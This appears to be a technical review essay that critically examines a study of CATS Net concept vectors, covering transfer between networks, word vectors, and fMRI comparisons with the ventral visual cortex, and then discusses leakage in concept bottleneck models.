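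Yes/No accuracy on the missing category averaged 0.729 over the 100 pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.078. Guo and colleagues give chance as 0.5, so the test presumably had equal numbers of matching and mismatched photographs. Accuracy on the missing category is better evidence of an organised concept space than accuracy on trained categories. Networks with fixed random vectors did nearly as well as CATS Net on categories they had trained on, but a random vector carries no information about a category the student has not learned.

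### What a translator can learn from 99 categories

Guo and colleagues also compared distances in the teacher's and student's spaces directly and report a correlation of 0.35, far higher than the 0.02 estimated for two CATS Nets trained on ImageNet. By the method used earlier, a correlation of 0.35 implies that, given two pairs of categories, the same pair would be farther apart in both spaces about 62% of the time.

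However, the reported effect size of 0.38 doesn't fit a mean correlation of 0.35. The effect size is the mean divided by the standard deviation over the 100 pairs, so the standard deviation would have to be 0.92. Since correlations lie between −1 and 1, almost every pair would have to be close to one of those extremes. Perhaps 0.35 describes a single pair and the mean is lower. If the effect size is right and the correlations roughly follow a bell curve, about a third of the pairs had no positive correlation.

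Only the translator's result on the missing category can test whether the two concept spaces have common structure. The translator has about 2.3 million weights and 9,603 training vectors, but only 99 different targets, so it could learn to match the 99 shared categories even if their arrangements in the two spaces were unrelated.

What the translator does with the apple vector depends on how it fills the gaps between the categories it knows. When an input could belong to either of two categories, the output with the lowest expected squared error is a weighted average of their targets. If the teacher's apple vector looks 60% like a pear and 40% like an orange, the natural output is

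0.6 × (student's pear vector) + 0.4 × (student's orange vector)

The translator will probably produce such a blend for apple, because it was trained only to produce the student's 99 existing vectors, but this is not guaranteed, since apple is outside the training data. The blend would mean roughly "somewhere between pear and orange". That can be useful, and people explain a quince in much the same way, but it would convey apple's position among concepts the student has already learned and little that is particular to apples.

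Guo and colleagues also compared distances at the translator's input with distances at its later layers. The correlation falls gradually from 0.93 to 0.29 at the output, which they interpret as controlled compression that preserves semantic relationships. But a perfect translator would output the student's own vectors for the shared categories, and pairs of these categories account for 4,851 of the 4,950 distances. The final correlation would then depend almost entirely on how similar the two spaces already were.

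### Would the pear vector do as well?

The comparison with chance does not show whether the student needed a message about apples, because the pear vector it already has might work on apples too.

An accuracy of 0.73 could mean that the student accepts 60% of apples and 14% of everything else. A pear vector might well achieve the same accuracy. CIFAR-100 groups apples with pears, oranges, sweet peppers and mushrooms, so if the mismatched photographs are chosen at random, only about 4% of them come from that group. A classifier that accepted the whole group and nothing else would score 0.98 on apples. A vector could therefore score well on this test by picking out fruit in general, or round things, rather than apples.

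In SEA-net's version of the experiment, the random vectors that Chen and colleagues used as a control did worse than the translated ones, so not just any vector works. But this control doesn't test whether a well-chosen existing vector would do as well as a translated one. A better control, which needs no further training, would score all 99 of the student's existing vectors on the apple test and report the best score and the score of the vector closest to the translated one. If the pear vector scored 0.72, the transfer would have added almost nothing. A second test could use only photographs of apples and pears, where a vector for fruit in general would score 0.5.

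The categories that transferred well also tended to do well with word vectors, as they had with the vector search. Chen and colleagues see this as a sign of common semantic structure. Similar neighbours would also produce this pattern, since all three methods should work well for apples if the student has learned pears and oranges, and poorly for a category with no close relatives.

The 0.729 accuracy should also be compared with accuracy after full training, which Guo and colleagues don't report for CATS Net. SEA-net's accuracy with full training ranged from 0.69 to 0.92 on these categories. If full training gave CATS Net 0.80, the transferred vectors would keep 76% of the gain over chance. If it gave 0.95, they would keep 51%. Another useful comparison is the frozen student's accuracy with the best vector it can find from real photographs of apples. The gap between 0.729 and that score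 would measure how much accuracy is lost in translation, and the gap between that score and full training would measure how much is lost to limitations in the student's weights.

### A shared extractor that already knew many of the categories

The teacher and student networks are trained separately, but they are not fully independent because they share a feature extractor. Guo and colleagues state that they used the pretrained ResNet50 for the whole study, so both networks receive the same 2,048 features for any photograph and differ only in their CA module, TS module and vectors. Both learn which of these features go with pears and which go with buses, and this alone would make their concept spaces somewhat similar.

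This is a common weakness in research on communication between networks. *Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games* (2021) points out that most such models take their object representations from fixed, pretrained networks, so their results concern how the language relates to that input, not how the agents see. That study varied the agents' visual processing instead. A similar experiment should be easy with CATS Net, which performs about equally well with a vision transformer as its extractor. Guo and colleagues could pair a ResNet50 teacher with a transformer student. Both extractors learned from ImageNet's labels, so an extractor trained without labels on other photographs would make a stronger test.

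The labels also mean that some "unseen" categories are not new to the student's extractor. ImageNet-1k includes Granny Smith apples, oranges, bell peppers, lions, tractors and streetcars, which all match or overlap with CIFAR-100 categories. Even if the student has never learned the lion category, its extractor has trained on hundreds of labelled photographs of lions. The extractor probably already has the features for recognising them, and the student lacks only a vector that selects those features. Other CIFAR-100 categories, such as pear, tulip, cloud and woman, have no ImageNet category of their own.

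Comparing transfer accuracy between these two sets of categories would show how much the extractor contributes. The source data that Guo and colleagues published with the article should make this possible without new training. ImageNet coverage is unlikely to explain all of the variation in accuracy, because bee and keyboard both have ImageNet categories and SEA-net still did comparatively badly on them when it had to rely on a search.

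### Vectors taken from words and human judgments

A second set of experiments used no teacher. Guo and colleagues took word vectors for the 100 category names from fastText, a collection of word vectors derived from text, and reduced them from 300 numbers to 20. They trained a network on 99 categories with these vectors fixed, so that training changed only the weights. Then they gave it the word vector for the missing category. Accuracy averaged 0.747, with a standard deviation of 0.093, about the same as the 0.729 obtained with the teacher. The 95% confidence intervals overlap.

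No translator is necessary here because the word vectors already place all 100 names in one space, with apple close to pear and orange. The CA module has learned suitable gates for pear and orange, and it will tend to compute similar gates for a vector near theirs.

Word vectors worked no better than random ones on categories that the network had trained on, since any distinct vectors would do for those. An organised space helps mainly with new categories, because a new category's vector has to be in a useful place before the network has seen any labelled examples of it.

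The result shows that CATS Net can use the structure of word vectors. To test whether it also develops such a structure from photographs, Guo and colleagues compared the distances between word vectors with those between vectors that CATS Net had learned on CIFAR-100. The correlation was 0.24 (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.37). At that correlation, whichever of two pairs is farther apart in one space would also be farther apart in the other about 58% of the time.

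The remaining test used SPOSE49, whose vectors come from people's similarity judgments. Guo and colleagues randomly chose 100 of the 1,854 categories in the THINGS database and left out one per run. Accuracy averaged 0.697. They call this comparable to the result with word vectors, but the two tests used different photographs and categories, so the averages don't show which kind of vector works better.

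Accuracy also varied much more from category to category, with a standard deviation of 0.158. If the accuracies roughly follow a bell curve, about one category in ten was at or below chance. Small test sets could explain some of the variation. THINGS has only about 14 photographs per category, and with 14 matches and 14 mismatches, luck alone would give a standard deviation of nearly 0.09.

This experiment is more promising for understanding the concept vectors, because the SPOSE49 dimensions that control the network already have names, such as food and metal. But the names describe how people judge objects, and the network may have learned to associate the same numbers with something else, such as the plates and tables that often appear with food in the photographs. Raising the food value and testing the network on food without plates and plates without food would distinguish the two associations,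 but Guo and colleagues report no such test.

### Networks that could communicate about noise

Two networks can learn to communicate with a signal that stands for nothing a person would recognise. Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, studied a game for two networks, a sender and a receiver. Both get the features of the same two photographs, which show different kinds of object. The sender's input also identifies one photograph as the target. The sender picks one of 100 symbols, and the receiver has to identify the target from that symbol. The networks learn together, and both receive a reward when the receiver is right.

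The game succeeded in 96 of 100 runs. In those runs, the sender's distances between images ended up correlating at 0.98 with the receiver's, but at only 0.33 with the distances between the original image features.

On average, photographs of the same kind of object became less similar in the networks than they were in the input. The similarity of two photographs of avocados dropped from 0.82 in the input to −0.27 in the sender, while that of a cabin and a telephone rose from 0.02 to 0.94. This counts against the harmless explanation that the networks had stopped distinguishing one dog from another because the game never required it, which should have made photographs of the same kind of object more similar.

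Bouchacourt and Baroni then replaced the photographs with random noise. Networks trained on photographs still identified the right noise image 95% of the time, against 50% by chance. For more than 99% of the noise pairs, the sender's preferred symbol changed when the other image became the target. The symbols therefore seem to express low-level differences between the two images rather than what either one shows. To encourage more concept-like symbols, they also tried giving the two networks different photographs of the same kinds of object. Accuracy on noise was still 87%, and only 19 of 100 runs with this version succeeded.

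CATS Net can't fail in exactly this way, because the student judges one photograph at a time and a signal about the difference between two images would be useless. Teacher and student also train separately, so they can't develop a private code together. Guo and colleagues present separate training followed by alignment as a more biologically plausible alternative to training communicating networks together. Still, the correlation of 0.98 is a reason not to treat agreement between networks as agreement with people. A CATS Net teacher and student might both identify apples by a red patch on a plain background. Removing the object from each photograph and keeping the background would be a fair equivalent of the noise test.

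Other set-ups have produced more meaningful signals. *Interpretable agent communication from scratch* reports that two networks developed a largely interpretable protocol, which also worked for object types absent from their training data. Those networks learned visual features from scratch, so they didn't depend on a pretrained extractor either.

### The case for convergence

The Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, is one reason to expect separately trained networks to share concepts. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarises it as the claim that increasingly capable models converge on a shared statistical representation of the world, despite differences in architecture, training data and type of input. If the hypothesis is right, two CATS Nets resemble each other partly because both have learned the structure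 of the same world, and they would still resemble each other if they used different extractors.

Translation between text models provides some of the best support for this view. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) presents vec2vec, a method that converts one model's text embeddings into another's without any matched pairs. The converted embeddings keep enough meaning for someone to infer attributes of the original documents. CATS Net's translator needs 99 matched categories and works between networks with the same extractor, so vec2vec is much stronger evidence that different models can arrive at compatible spaces. However, this evidence comes mainly from text models, with only preliminary results for CLIP, a model of images and text.

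*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that part of the evidence for convergence is an artefact of measurement. Many common measures give two unrelated representations a positive similarity score, which rises with the number of dimensions relative to the number of items. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and keep the best score, so models with more layers have more chances of a high one. Larger models tend to have more dimensions and more layers, so they can appear to converge even when they don't.

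To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of items between the two models. They recomputed the score for many shuffles, choosing the best layer again each time, and counted only the part of the original score that exceeded the shuffled scores. Most of the convergence in overall structure disappeared. The models still agreed on which items are close neighbours, but not on the distances to them.

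Neighbour measures have a low and predictable chance level. If each item has k nearest neighbours among n items, unrelated spaces share on average a fraction

k / (n − 1)

of them. For the five nearest neighbours among 100 categories, that is 5/99, or about 5%, whatever the number of dimensions.

The two artefacts matter little for CATS Net, because every concept vector has 20 numbers and there is no choice of layers. The finding about neighbours matters more. If it extends to concept vectors, a translator could place apple near pear and orange in the student's space but would have little basis for positioning it more precisely. The pear vector might then work almost as well for apple as the translated one. Comparing each category's five nearest neighbours in the teacher and the student would quickly show how much local structure they share.

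*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) raises the more basic objection that nobody can assess a claim of convergence until it specifies what to compare and which transformations to ignore. A ten-layer translator ignores almost any transformation, at least for the categories it has trained on. A linear translator would be a far stricter test. It would have 400 weights to reproduce the 1,980 numbers in the student's 99 vectors, so it could succeed only if the two spaces were closely related. It would also suit CATS Net, because it can undo the kind of stretching and rotation that a network's answers do not determine. Guo and colleagues report results only for the ten-layer translator.

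Even a good linear translation would not show what the vectors represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that without a criterion for a representation's content, apparent alignment may partly reflect spurious correlation, and calls for an analysis based on tasks. The transfer experiment partly provides this, since the translated vector has to work in a task. It also illustrates what philosophers call the disjunction problem. If a vector makes the student answer Yes to apples and often to pears, it could mean "apple", with some mistakes, or "apple or pear", with none. Measuring accuracy on apples and random mismatches would not distinguish between these two meanings.

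### Sending a task in words

Riveland and Pouget (2024), in *Natural language instructions induce compositional generalization in networks of neurons*, used ordinary sentences as the message. They trained networks on simple tasks from psychology experiments, using a pretrained language model to turn the written instructions into an embedding, which was the control input. Given only the instruction for a task they had never trained on, the best networks averaged 83% correct. A network could also learn a new task from feedback on its responses and describe it in words, and a partner network then used the description to perform the task.

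The score isn't comparable with CATS Net's 0.729, because the tasks and the chance levels differ. A person can read the sentence and check whether it describes the new task or only a familiar one that resembles it. But the language model supplied this common language, much as fastText does in the word-vector experiment, so the networks didn't have to develop it. The teacher and student in CATS Net learn their vectors without words, which makes their experiment a better test of whether networks develop compatible concepts on their own, but also makes the messages harder to read. The most practical way to read one is probably to list the student's categories closest to the translated vector. For apple, that list would also show which old vectors to try as a substitute.

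## Comparing CATS Net with brain activity

Guo and colleagues also compared CATS Net's concept space with the human brain. They used functional MRI scans from one of their earlier studies, in which people named pictures of objects. Functional MRI tracks blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. If the brain organises concepts as CATS Net does, objects with similar concept vectors should evoke similar patterns of activity.

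### The scans and the vectors

The study recruited 29 native Mandarin speakers, but three moved their heads too much for their data to be usable. The remaining 26 named 95 objects aloud: 32 animals, 35 small artefacts that a person can handle and 28 large ones. One picture of each object, on a white background, appeared for 0.8 seconds in each of six runs. For every person and brain region, Guo and colleagues measured the distance between the activity patterns for each pair of objects, which gives 4,465 distances.

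To get CATS Net vectors for the same objects, Guo and colleagues took the 30 networks trained on ImageNet, discarded their concept vectors and froze their weights. In each network, they started 95 new vectors at random points and adjusted them until they converged. They did this 100 times per network and averaged each network's 100 distance tables.

Averaging removes most of the influence of the random starting points, so any remaining disagreement between networks should come mainly from their weights. However, any single set of 95 vectors has a noisier geometry than the averaged one that Guo and colleagues compared with the brain. The search also required each vector to suit only one picture, although the frozen weights may favour a vector that works for a whole category, such as dogs.

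### A weak match in visual cortex

The main comparison used the ventral occipitotemporal cortex (VOTC), a region on the underside of the back of the brain that is involved in recognising objects. Guo and colleagues wanted to know whether the concept vectors resemble brain activity in ways that the image features don't already explain. They therefore used a partial correlation. If C, B and F are the distance tables for concepts, brain and image features, it is

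ρ(C, B given F) = (ρ_CB − ρ_CF ρ_BF) / √((1 − ρ_CF²)(1 − ρ_BF²))

The table gives the results for the VOTC and two other networks of brain regions. Each score is an average over the 26 people.

| What Guo and colleagues compared | Brain region | Score | Noise ceiling | Image features controlled for? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CATS Net's concept vectors | VOTC | 0.04 | 0.25 | Yes |
| SPOSE49 | VOTC | 0.056 | Not given | Not stated |
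| ResNet50 | VOTC | 0.007 | Not given | Not stated |
| First CA layer | Semantic-control network | 0.02 | 0.24 | No |
| First CA layer | Multiple-demand network | 0.01 | 0.27 | No |

At a score of 0.04, CATS Net and one person's VOTC would agree about 51% of the time on which of two pairs of objects is farther apart. At the noise ceiling, they would agree about 58% of the time. The brain data are noisy, but CATS Net reaches only 16% of the score that Guo and colleagues estimate is attainable.

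Even SPOSE49, which is built from human similarity judgments, scores only 0.056, and CATS Net scores about 70% of that. CATS Net scores almost six times as high as its own feature extractor, ResNet50. This is some evidence that learning the concept vectors added brain-like structure, although CATS Net had the benefit of averaging over 100 searches.

However, ResNet50's low score weakens the control for image features. The brain's distances correlate with those of the features at only 0.007, so controlling for the features changes little. Even if the concept distances correlated with the feature distances at 0.5, a controlled score of 0.04 would correspond to an uncontrolled score of 0.038. Guo and colleagues conclude that the concept vectors capture something "significantly beyond canonical visual features", but they have ruled out only one set of visual distances, which hardly matched the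 VOTC. Objects' outlines or textures could still explain the match between the concept vectors and the VOTC.

The noise ceiling is also lower than it should be for judging any particular network. Guo and colleagues calculate it from two reliabilities, one for each person's brain data and one for the networks:

ceiling ≈ √(reliability of the person × reliability of the network)

With hypothetical reliabilities of 0.2 and 0.3, the ceiling is about 0.25. The second reliability is below 1 because separately trained networks disagree, not because of measurement error. Setting it to 1 would raise the ceiling to 0.45, and a score of 0.04 would then be only 9% of the ceiling.

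### Gates and semantic control

Guo and colleagues also compared the CA module with the brain's semantic-control network, which helps people select the knowledge a situation requires. They used the multiple-demand network as a comparison because it supports control in many kinds of task. Evidence from patients, brain imaging and magnetic stimulation suggests that the two networks are distinct, although difficult semantic tasks recruit both, according to a lecture abstract on the seminar site World Wide, *The neural basis of flexible semantic cognition* (2022).

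The first CA layer, which sets the 2,048 gates on the image features, scored 0.02 for the semantic-control network and 0.01 for the multiple-demand network. The difference is statistically significant, but both scores are tiny. Guo and colleagues didn't control for image features here because, they argued, the semantic-control network regulates access to information and doesn't represent visual content. That reason is questionable because the CA module's vectors come from a search that used image features, so objects that look alike may get similar gates.

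In a search of the whole brain, the first CA layer matched frontal and parietal regions, but also the lateral occipital complex and the posterior fusiform gyrus, which are known for their role in object vision. The VOTC region that Guo and colleagues used for the concept vectors includes parts of these two visual areas, so the two layers' matches may overlap. Applying the same control to both layers in every region would show more clearly whether concepts and gates correspond to different parts of the brain.

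The task is an even bigger obstacle, because CATS Net's gates change with the question, but the people in the scanner always had the same task, naming the object. They never judged whether a picture of a lifeboat showed a seashore. The comparison can therefore show only that objects with similar gates evoke slightly similar activity in control regions. To test the gating mechanism, researchers could show the same picture with different Yes/No questions and check whether brain activity changes as the gates predict.

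### Which population the statistics describe

For the VOTC, Guo and colleagues report t(29) = 9.27. They averaged each trained network's scores over all 26 people, then tested whether the averages for the 30 networks were above zero, which gives the test 29 degrees of freedom. The positive result means that another CATS Net with a new random start would probably also match these people's brain activity for these pictures. It doesn't establish that the result would hold for other people or other objects.

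Training networks is also much cheaper than scanning people. With 300 networks and the same spread of scores, t would rise to about 29 without any new brain scans. All the networks share an image extractor, so a chance match with the brain data on the 95 pictures could appear in most of them.

Researchers could answer the question about people by averaging over the networks first and then testing across the 26 people. For the objects, they could shuffle the object labels, as Guo and colleagues did when comparing CATS Net with SPOSE49 and Binder65, or recompute the score with different subsets of objects. Guo and colleagues have published the brain data, so others could run these tests.

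### Fourteen networks that agree and sixteen that don't

Guo and colleagues then grouped the 30 networks by how similar their distance tables were. Fourteen formed a "high-consensus" group with a common arrangement of concepts, and the other 16 agreed less. The high-consensus group's match to the VOTC was 0.02 higher on average. Given the overall average of 0.04, this implies scores of roughly 0.05 for the high-consensus group and 0.03 for the others. The difference for Binder65 was 0.11.

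Guo and colleagues sorted the networks into two groups using k-means clustering, which always returns the number of groups requested. It would have split the networks in two even if they varied smoothly. The researchers describe the pattern in the first group as dominant, but fewer than half of the networks had it.

This result suggests that training does not always produce the same concept space, even when networks share the same design, training data and image extractor and differ only in their random starts. A researcher who worked out what the regions of one network's concept space mean could not assume that they mean the same in another. Researchers could train several networks and study one that agrees well with the others. This would require no human data, but the expected gain in brain similarity is small.

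Guo and colleagues suggest from this result that brains and artificial networks may face equivalent pressures and therefore organise meaning in similar ways. A simpler explanation is that every network's distance table mixes a common pattern with something peculiar to that network. Suppose the common pattern correlates with brain activity at 0.06. A network that correlates with the common pattern at 0.8 would then correlate with brain activity at about 0.05, and a network that correlates with the pattern at 0.5 would correlate with brain activity at 0.03. Two networks of the first kind would correlate with each other at 0.64, and two of the second kind at 0.25. The networks that agree most would therefore also match the brain best, whether the common pattern came from ImageNet's labels, the shared design or something else.

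The 16 other networks may also be less different than they look, because two networks can arrange their vectors differently and still give the same answers. Comparing the two groups' Yes scores would show whether they do give the same answers.

### How RSA can match systems that work differently

Even a much higher score would not show that CATS Net and the brain rely on the same properties of objects. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues built networks that don't process images as a brain does but can still match brain data as well as ordinary networks do (*Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, 2022).

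One experiment added a small white patch to each of the images that researchers had shown to macaques. The patch's position indicated the image's category, and the positions were chosen so that categories with similar activity in the monkeys' inferior temporal cortex had patches close together. Networks trained on these images relied entirely on the patch, and their accuracy fell to around chance without it. But with the patch present, their distance tables matched the monkeys' brain activity as well as the tables from a network trained on ordinary images did. The match scores were significantly lower when the patch positions were unrelated to the brain activity.

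The researchers had to use the brain data to arrange the patches in that experiment, which makes such a coincidence seem unlikely in practice. Their next experiment, on human brain data, removed this step. They placed a single telltale pixel according to the category hierarchy alone, with animate categories near each other and away from inanimate ones, and faces nearer to other faces than to bodies. The networks again matched the brain as well as a normally trained network did. Real properties could have the same effect as the pixel, because a dog is more like a cat than like a ship in colour, texture and shape.

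The same problem could arise with the 95 objects in the CATS Net study. If the VOTC separated animals from artefacts by one property and CATS Net by another, their tables would still correlate. The white backgrounds rule out scenery as the explanation, but not outline or texture. A better set of pictures would vary these properties independently. For example, it could include a snake, a tortoise and a rope, since the snake is an animal like the tortoise but looks more like the rope.

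Dujmović and colleagues still consider RSA useful for comparing brain data with tables built from specific hypotheses, such as one based only on brightness. They acknowledge that their experiments don't show whether hidden coincidences of this kind produced the results of existing studies.

Some defenders of RSA reply that a concept's meaning depends on its relations to other concepts, so two systems with the same distances represent the world alike by definition. Dujmović and colleagues answer that the distances depend on the chosen images. In a simple simulation, two ways of processing the same inputs produced highly correlated distance tables for birds and bicycles but not for dogs and aeroplanes. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* also supports RSA, arguing that the full distance table captures what information any linear decoder could extract. This is a good reason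 to care about geometry, but it applies to complete distance tables, and two tables with a rank correlation of 0.04 could support very different decoders.

Low similarity scores can also be misleading. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) compared small networks trained to output features of varying difficulty. The easy features dominated the distances, so two networks that both computed whether a sum was odd or even, for two sets of features, looked less similar to each other than either did to a network that computed only simple linear features.

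### A model that separates concepts from control

An older model is a useful comparison because it makes predictions about behaviour and brain damage. *Reverse-Engineering the Cortical Architecture for Controlled Semantic Cognition* (Jackson, Rogers and Lambon Ralph, 2021) starts from two human abilities. People can recognise a concept such as a piano across many situations, and they can pick out what matters at the moment, such as its weight when they move it or its keys when they play it.

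Jackson and colleagues built seven network architectures with equal numbers of hidden units and connections. Each learned 16 artificial items with features in three modalities, such as picture, word and action. A control signal specified which modality the task needed. The best architecture had a single deep hub that combined all three modalities, plus a few shortcut connections to it. Applying the control signal to the hub instead of the layers nearest the senses lowered the correlation between the network's best layer and the true similarities of the items by about 0.32. Control at the hub made the network's concepts too dependent on the current task.

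The architecture was chosen for the quality of its concepts and only then compared with the brain. Adding noise to the model's control signal produced more responses that were inappropriate to the task, while cutting connections to its hub produced more responses of the right type but with the wrong content. Similarly, people with damage to control regions may call a squirrel "acorn", while people with semantic dementia, which damages the anterior temporal lobes, may call a zebra "horse". The model also reproduced a brain-imaging result in which the same word activated different regions depending on whether people had to retrieve an object's colour or its action.

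In CATS Net, as in this model, control acts on features. But the concept vector is the control signal in CATS Net, and there is no second input to select a piano's weight instead of its sound. CATS Net therefore lacks the main function of semantic control as Jackson and colleagues use the term, so the label fits its CA module poorly.

The older model also places concepts in a different part of the brain. *Controlled Semantic Cognition* (Jackson, Orban and Tiesinga, 2026) explains that damage to the anterior temporal lobes makes people lose concepts, while damage to other regions that respond to concepts doesn't. The VOTC region in the CATS Net study covers more posterior, largely visual areas. A network trained only on photographs could plausibly match activity in those areas without having anything like the brain's store of concepts.

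The 2021 model is also limited because its world contains only 16 invented items. The 2026 paper found that its layout agrees well with recordings from electrodes inside the temporal pole, the front of this region. But those recordings came from the right hemisphere while patients watched short videos of actors, and semantic control relies mostly on the left hemisphere.

### Brain similarity and readable concepts

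Brain similarity is at best indirect evidence that a person can understand a concept space. If two objects are close together both in CATS Net and in the VOTC, people may find the pairing sensible. But nobody can read the VOTC directly, so comparing the network with people's similarity judgments is a more direct test. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) notes that comparisons across systems mainly address how representations are structured, not what evidence establishes that a feature is represented. A match with brain activity does not label the 20 numbers in a concept vector or predict what will happen when someone changes one of them. It also does not show which property of a photograph the classifier uses, since the networks that relied on a white patch still matched the brain well.

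SPOSE49 has named dimensions, yet it matches the VOTC only slightly better than CATS Net does, so a low score isn't evidence that concepts can't be interpreted.

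## Bottlenecks with human-named concepts, and concepts that set a classifier's weights

The 20 numbers in a CATS Net concept vector have no names, and comparisons with human judgments and brain scans haven't led to any. In a concept bottleneck model, each number has a name from the start because it is trained to predict a property that people have labelled in the training data.

### From photograph to attributes to species

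Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write the model as f(g(x)). The network g turns an image x into a list of concept values, and the classifier f predicts the label from that list alone. For birds they used CUB, a dataset of 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as "has black wings". Their f was a single linear layer, which gives each species a weighted sum of the attributes. An invented example with two species and two attributes:

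goldfinch = 2 × (black wings) + 1 × (yellow breast)

yellow warbler = 1.5 × (yellow breast)

A photograph of a goldfinch gets 0.9 for yellow breast but, because of glare, only 0.1 for black wings. Goldfinch scores 1.1 and yellow warbler 1.35, so the model incorrectly predicts yellow warbler. Someone who can see that the wings are black changes the 0.1 to 1. Goldfinch now scores 2.9, and the model predicts it without retraining.

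Training on the labels is what makes the axes readable. When Koh and colleagues trained both parts together, they minimised

L = L_label(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σⱼ L_concept(gⱼ(x), cⱼ)

where y is the true species, cⱼ is the true value of attribute j, and λ sets how much the attributes matter. Rotating the concept vectors and adjusting f to match would leave every species prediction unchanged, just as in CATS Net. But the number for black wings would then no longer match its label, and the second term would rise. The resulting models got about 97% of the attributes right. When Koh and colleagues instead trained an ordinary network on species alone and tried to read the attributes off its internal signals afterwards, they got 91%.

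The paper compares three ways of training f and g. In independent training, f learns from the true attributes and g learns separately. In sequential training, g learns first and f then learns from g's output. Joint training uses the combined formula above. The species error was about 24% for independent and sequential training and 20% for joint training, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network.

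The bottleneck also helped when backgrounds were misleading. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the pairings for testing. The ordinary network misclassified 63% of the birds and the joint bottleneck 48%, so using named attributes reduced the reliance on backgrounds but did not eliminate it.

To test corrections, they simulated an expert who supplies the true concept values. On knee X-rays, where the model grades arthritis from 0 to 3, correcting two of ten concepts cut the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Corrections also helped with birds, but a large gain required correcting several groups of attributes. In one joint model with a low λ, however, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones made the X-ray grades slightly less accurate, which shouldn't happen if f uses the concepts as their names suggest.

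### How a correct value can carry extra information

The design assumes that the concepts capture all the information in the image about the label, as Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) explain in *What's in the Bottle?*, a survey of more than 100 papers on these models. When the concepts don't, the model either loses the missing information or passes it through the concept values anyway, and the latter is called leakage.

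Suppose a dataset has four equally common birds and a single concept, "red wings":

| Species | True value | Network's value |
|---|---|---|
| Cardinal | 1 | 0.9 |
| Summer tanager | 1 | 0.7 |
| Blackbird | 0 | 0.3 |
| Crow | 0 | 0.1 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the network gets the concept right for every bird. The true concept can only narrow the species down to two, but the network's value distinguishes all four, so f can learn that 0.7 means tanager. A person would read 0.7 as "red wings, fairly sure" and miss that it also identifies the species. If that person confirms that the tanager's wings are red and sets the value to 1, it is then closest to the cardinal's value, and the model, which had classified the bird correctly, gets it wrong.

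### Experiments that exposed leakage

The knee X-rays allow a simple test because a single concept gives limited information about arthritis. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained joint models with one concept each. Their error in the grade ranged from 0.44 to 0.50 depending on the concept, compared with 0.59 to 0.80 for classifiers given the true value of the same concept. The joint models were therefore passing information about the grade through a number that should only have recorded something like a bone spur. With separate training, the errors were mostly close to those of classifiers given the true concept, and Margeloiu and colleagues suggested that independent training might be the only way to get the intended benefits of the design.

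In heat maps for the bird models, the "wing pattern" value depended on the whole bird, and the "leg color" value did not depend on the legs, even with independent training. Margeloiu and colleagues caution that the heat-map methods may not suit these models.

Training g first, without knowledge of the task, doesn't prevent leakage either. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a model to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones using two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed all fours and fives from the data, so both concepts were always false and a classifier using their true values could only guess. The model still got 69% right. Its concept values were probabilities, which also reflect how much an image looks like a 4 or a 5. A 9 tends to look more like a 4 than a 0 does, which helps to separate odd from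 even.

Concepts can be useful to a classifier even if they don't mean anything. Mahinpei and colleagues defined 100 concepts by random cuts through the space of possible images. A classifier told odd numbers from even ones 92% of the time using the network's soft values for these concepts, and 78% of the time using the true yes-or-no values, which is still far above chance. Rounding the values therefore reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it when there are many concepts.

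Another of their experiments left out a concept the task needed. The label was Yes if at least two of three independent quantities were positive, and the model had concepts for only two of them. Someone who knows those two can be certain of the label half the time and has to guess the other half, which gives an accuracy of 75%. The jointly trained model exceeded 90%. Adding a spare, unnamed number to the vector didn't help, because it didn't consistently represent the missing concept.

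Independent training has an advantage here because f is trained only on true concept values, so it can't learn to exploit the extra information in g's output. On birds, it was four percentage points less accurate than joint training, though some of that gap may have come from leakage.

### Measuring leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage by comparing how much the predicted and the true value of a concept reveal about the label. Their concepts-task leakage score for concept i is

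CTLᵢ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ, y)/H(y) − I(cᵢ, y)/H(y))

H(y) is the uncertainty about the label, and I is the amount by which knowing the concept reduces it. In the example with four birds, the uncertainty is 2 bits. The true concept removes 1 bit and the network's value removes both, so the score is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A second score, for interconcept leakage, applies the same idea to pairs of concepts:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ, ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ, cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)))

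It is positive if, say, the value for "red wings" reveals more about "long tail" than the real attributes do.

Leakage can be impossible to detect from accuracy alone. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on synthetic pictures of solid shapes, one with ten times the concept weight λ of the other. Both had perfect accuracy on the concepts and on the task. When the researchers replaced every predicted concept with its true value, one model lost no accuracy, while the other's accuracy was 67 percentage points below what its classifier could have achieved. The leakage scores did differ between the two models. Across eight datasets or variants, CTL's correlation with this kind of shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 (0.72 for birds).

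Their experiments also suggest what causes leakage. It rose when the concept labels had little weight in training, when concept values could carry more detail than the labels, when important concepts were missing, and when f was too simple for the task. The last cause is a problem because people often choose a linear f so that they can interpret it.

Later papers use this score and add other tests. *CBM-Bench* (2026) uses CTL and purity, a measure of whether each true concept has one clearly best match among the predicted concepts. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) retrains models on shuffled concept labels, which carry no information about the images, so high task accuracy must come from leakage. The label-free concept bottleneck model, which gets its concept values from a pretrained image-text model instead of human annotators, failed these tests.

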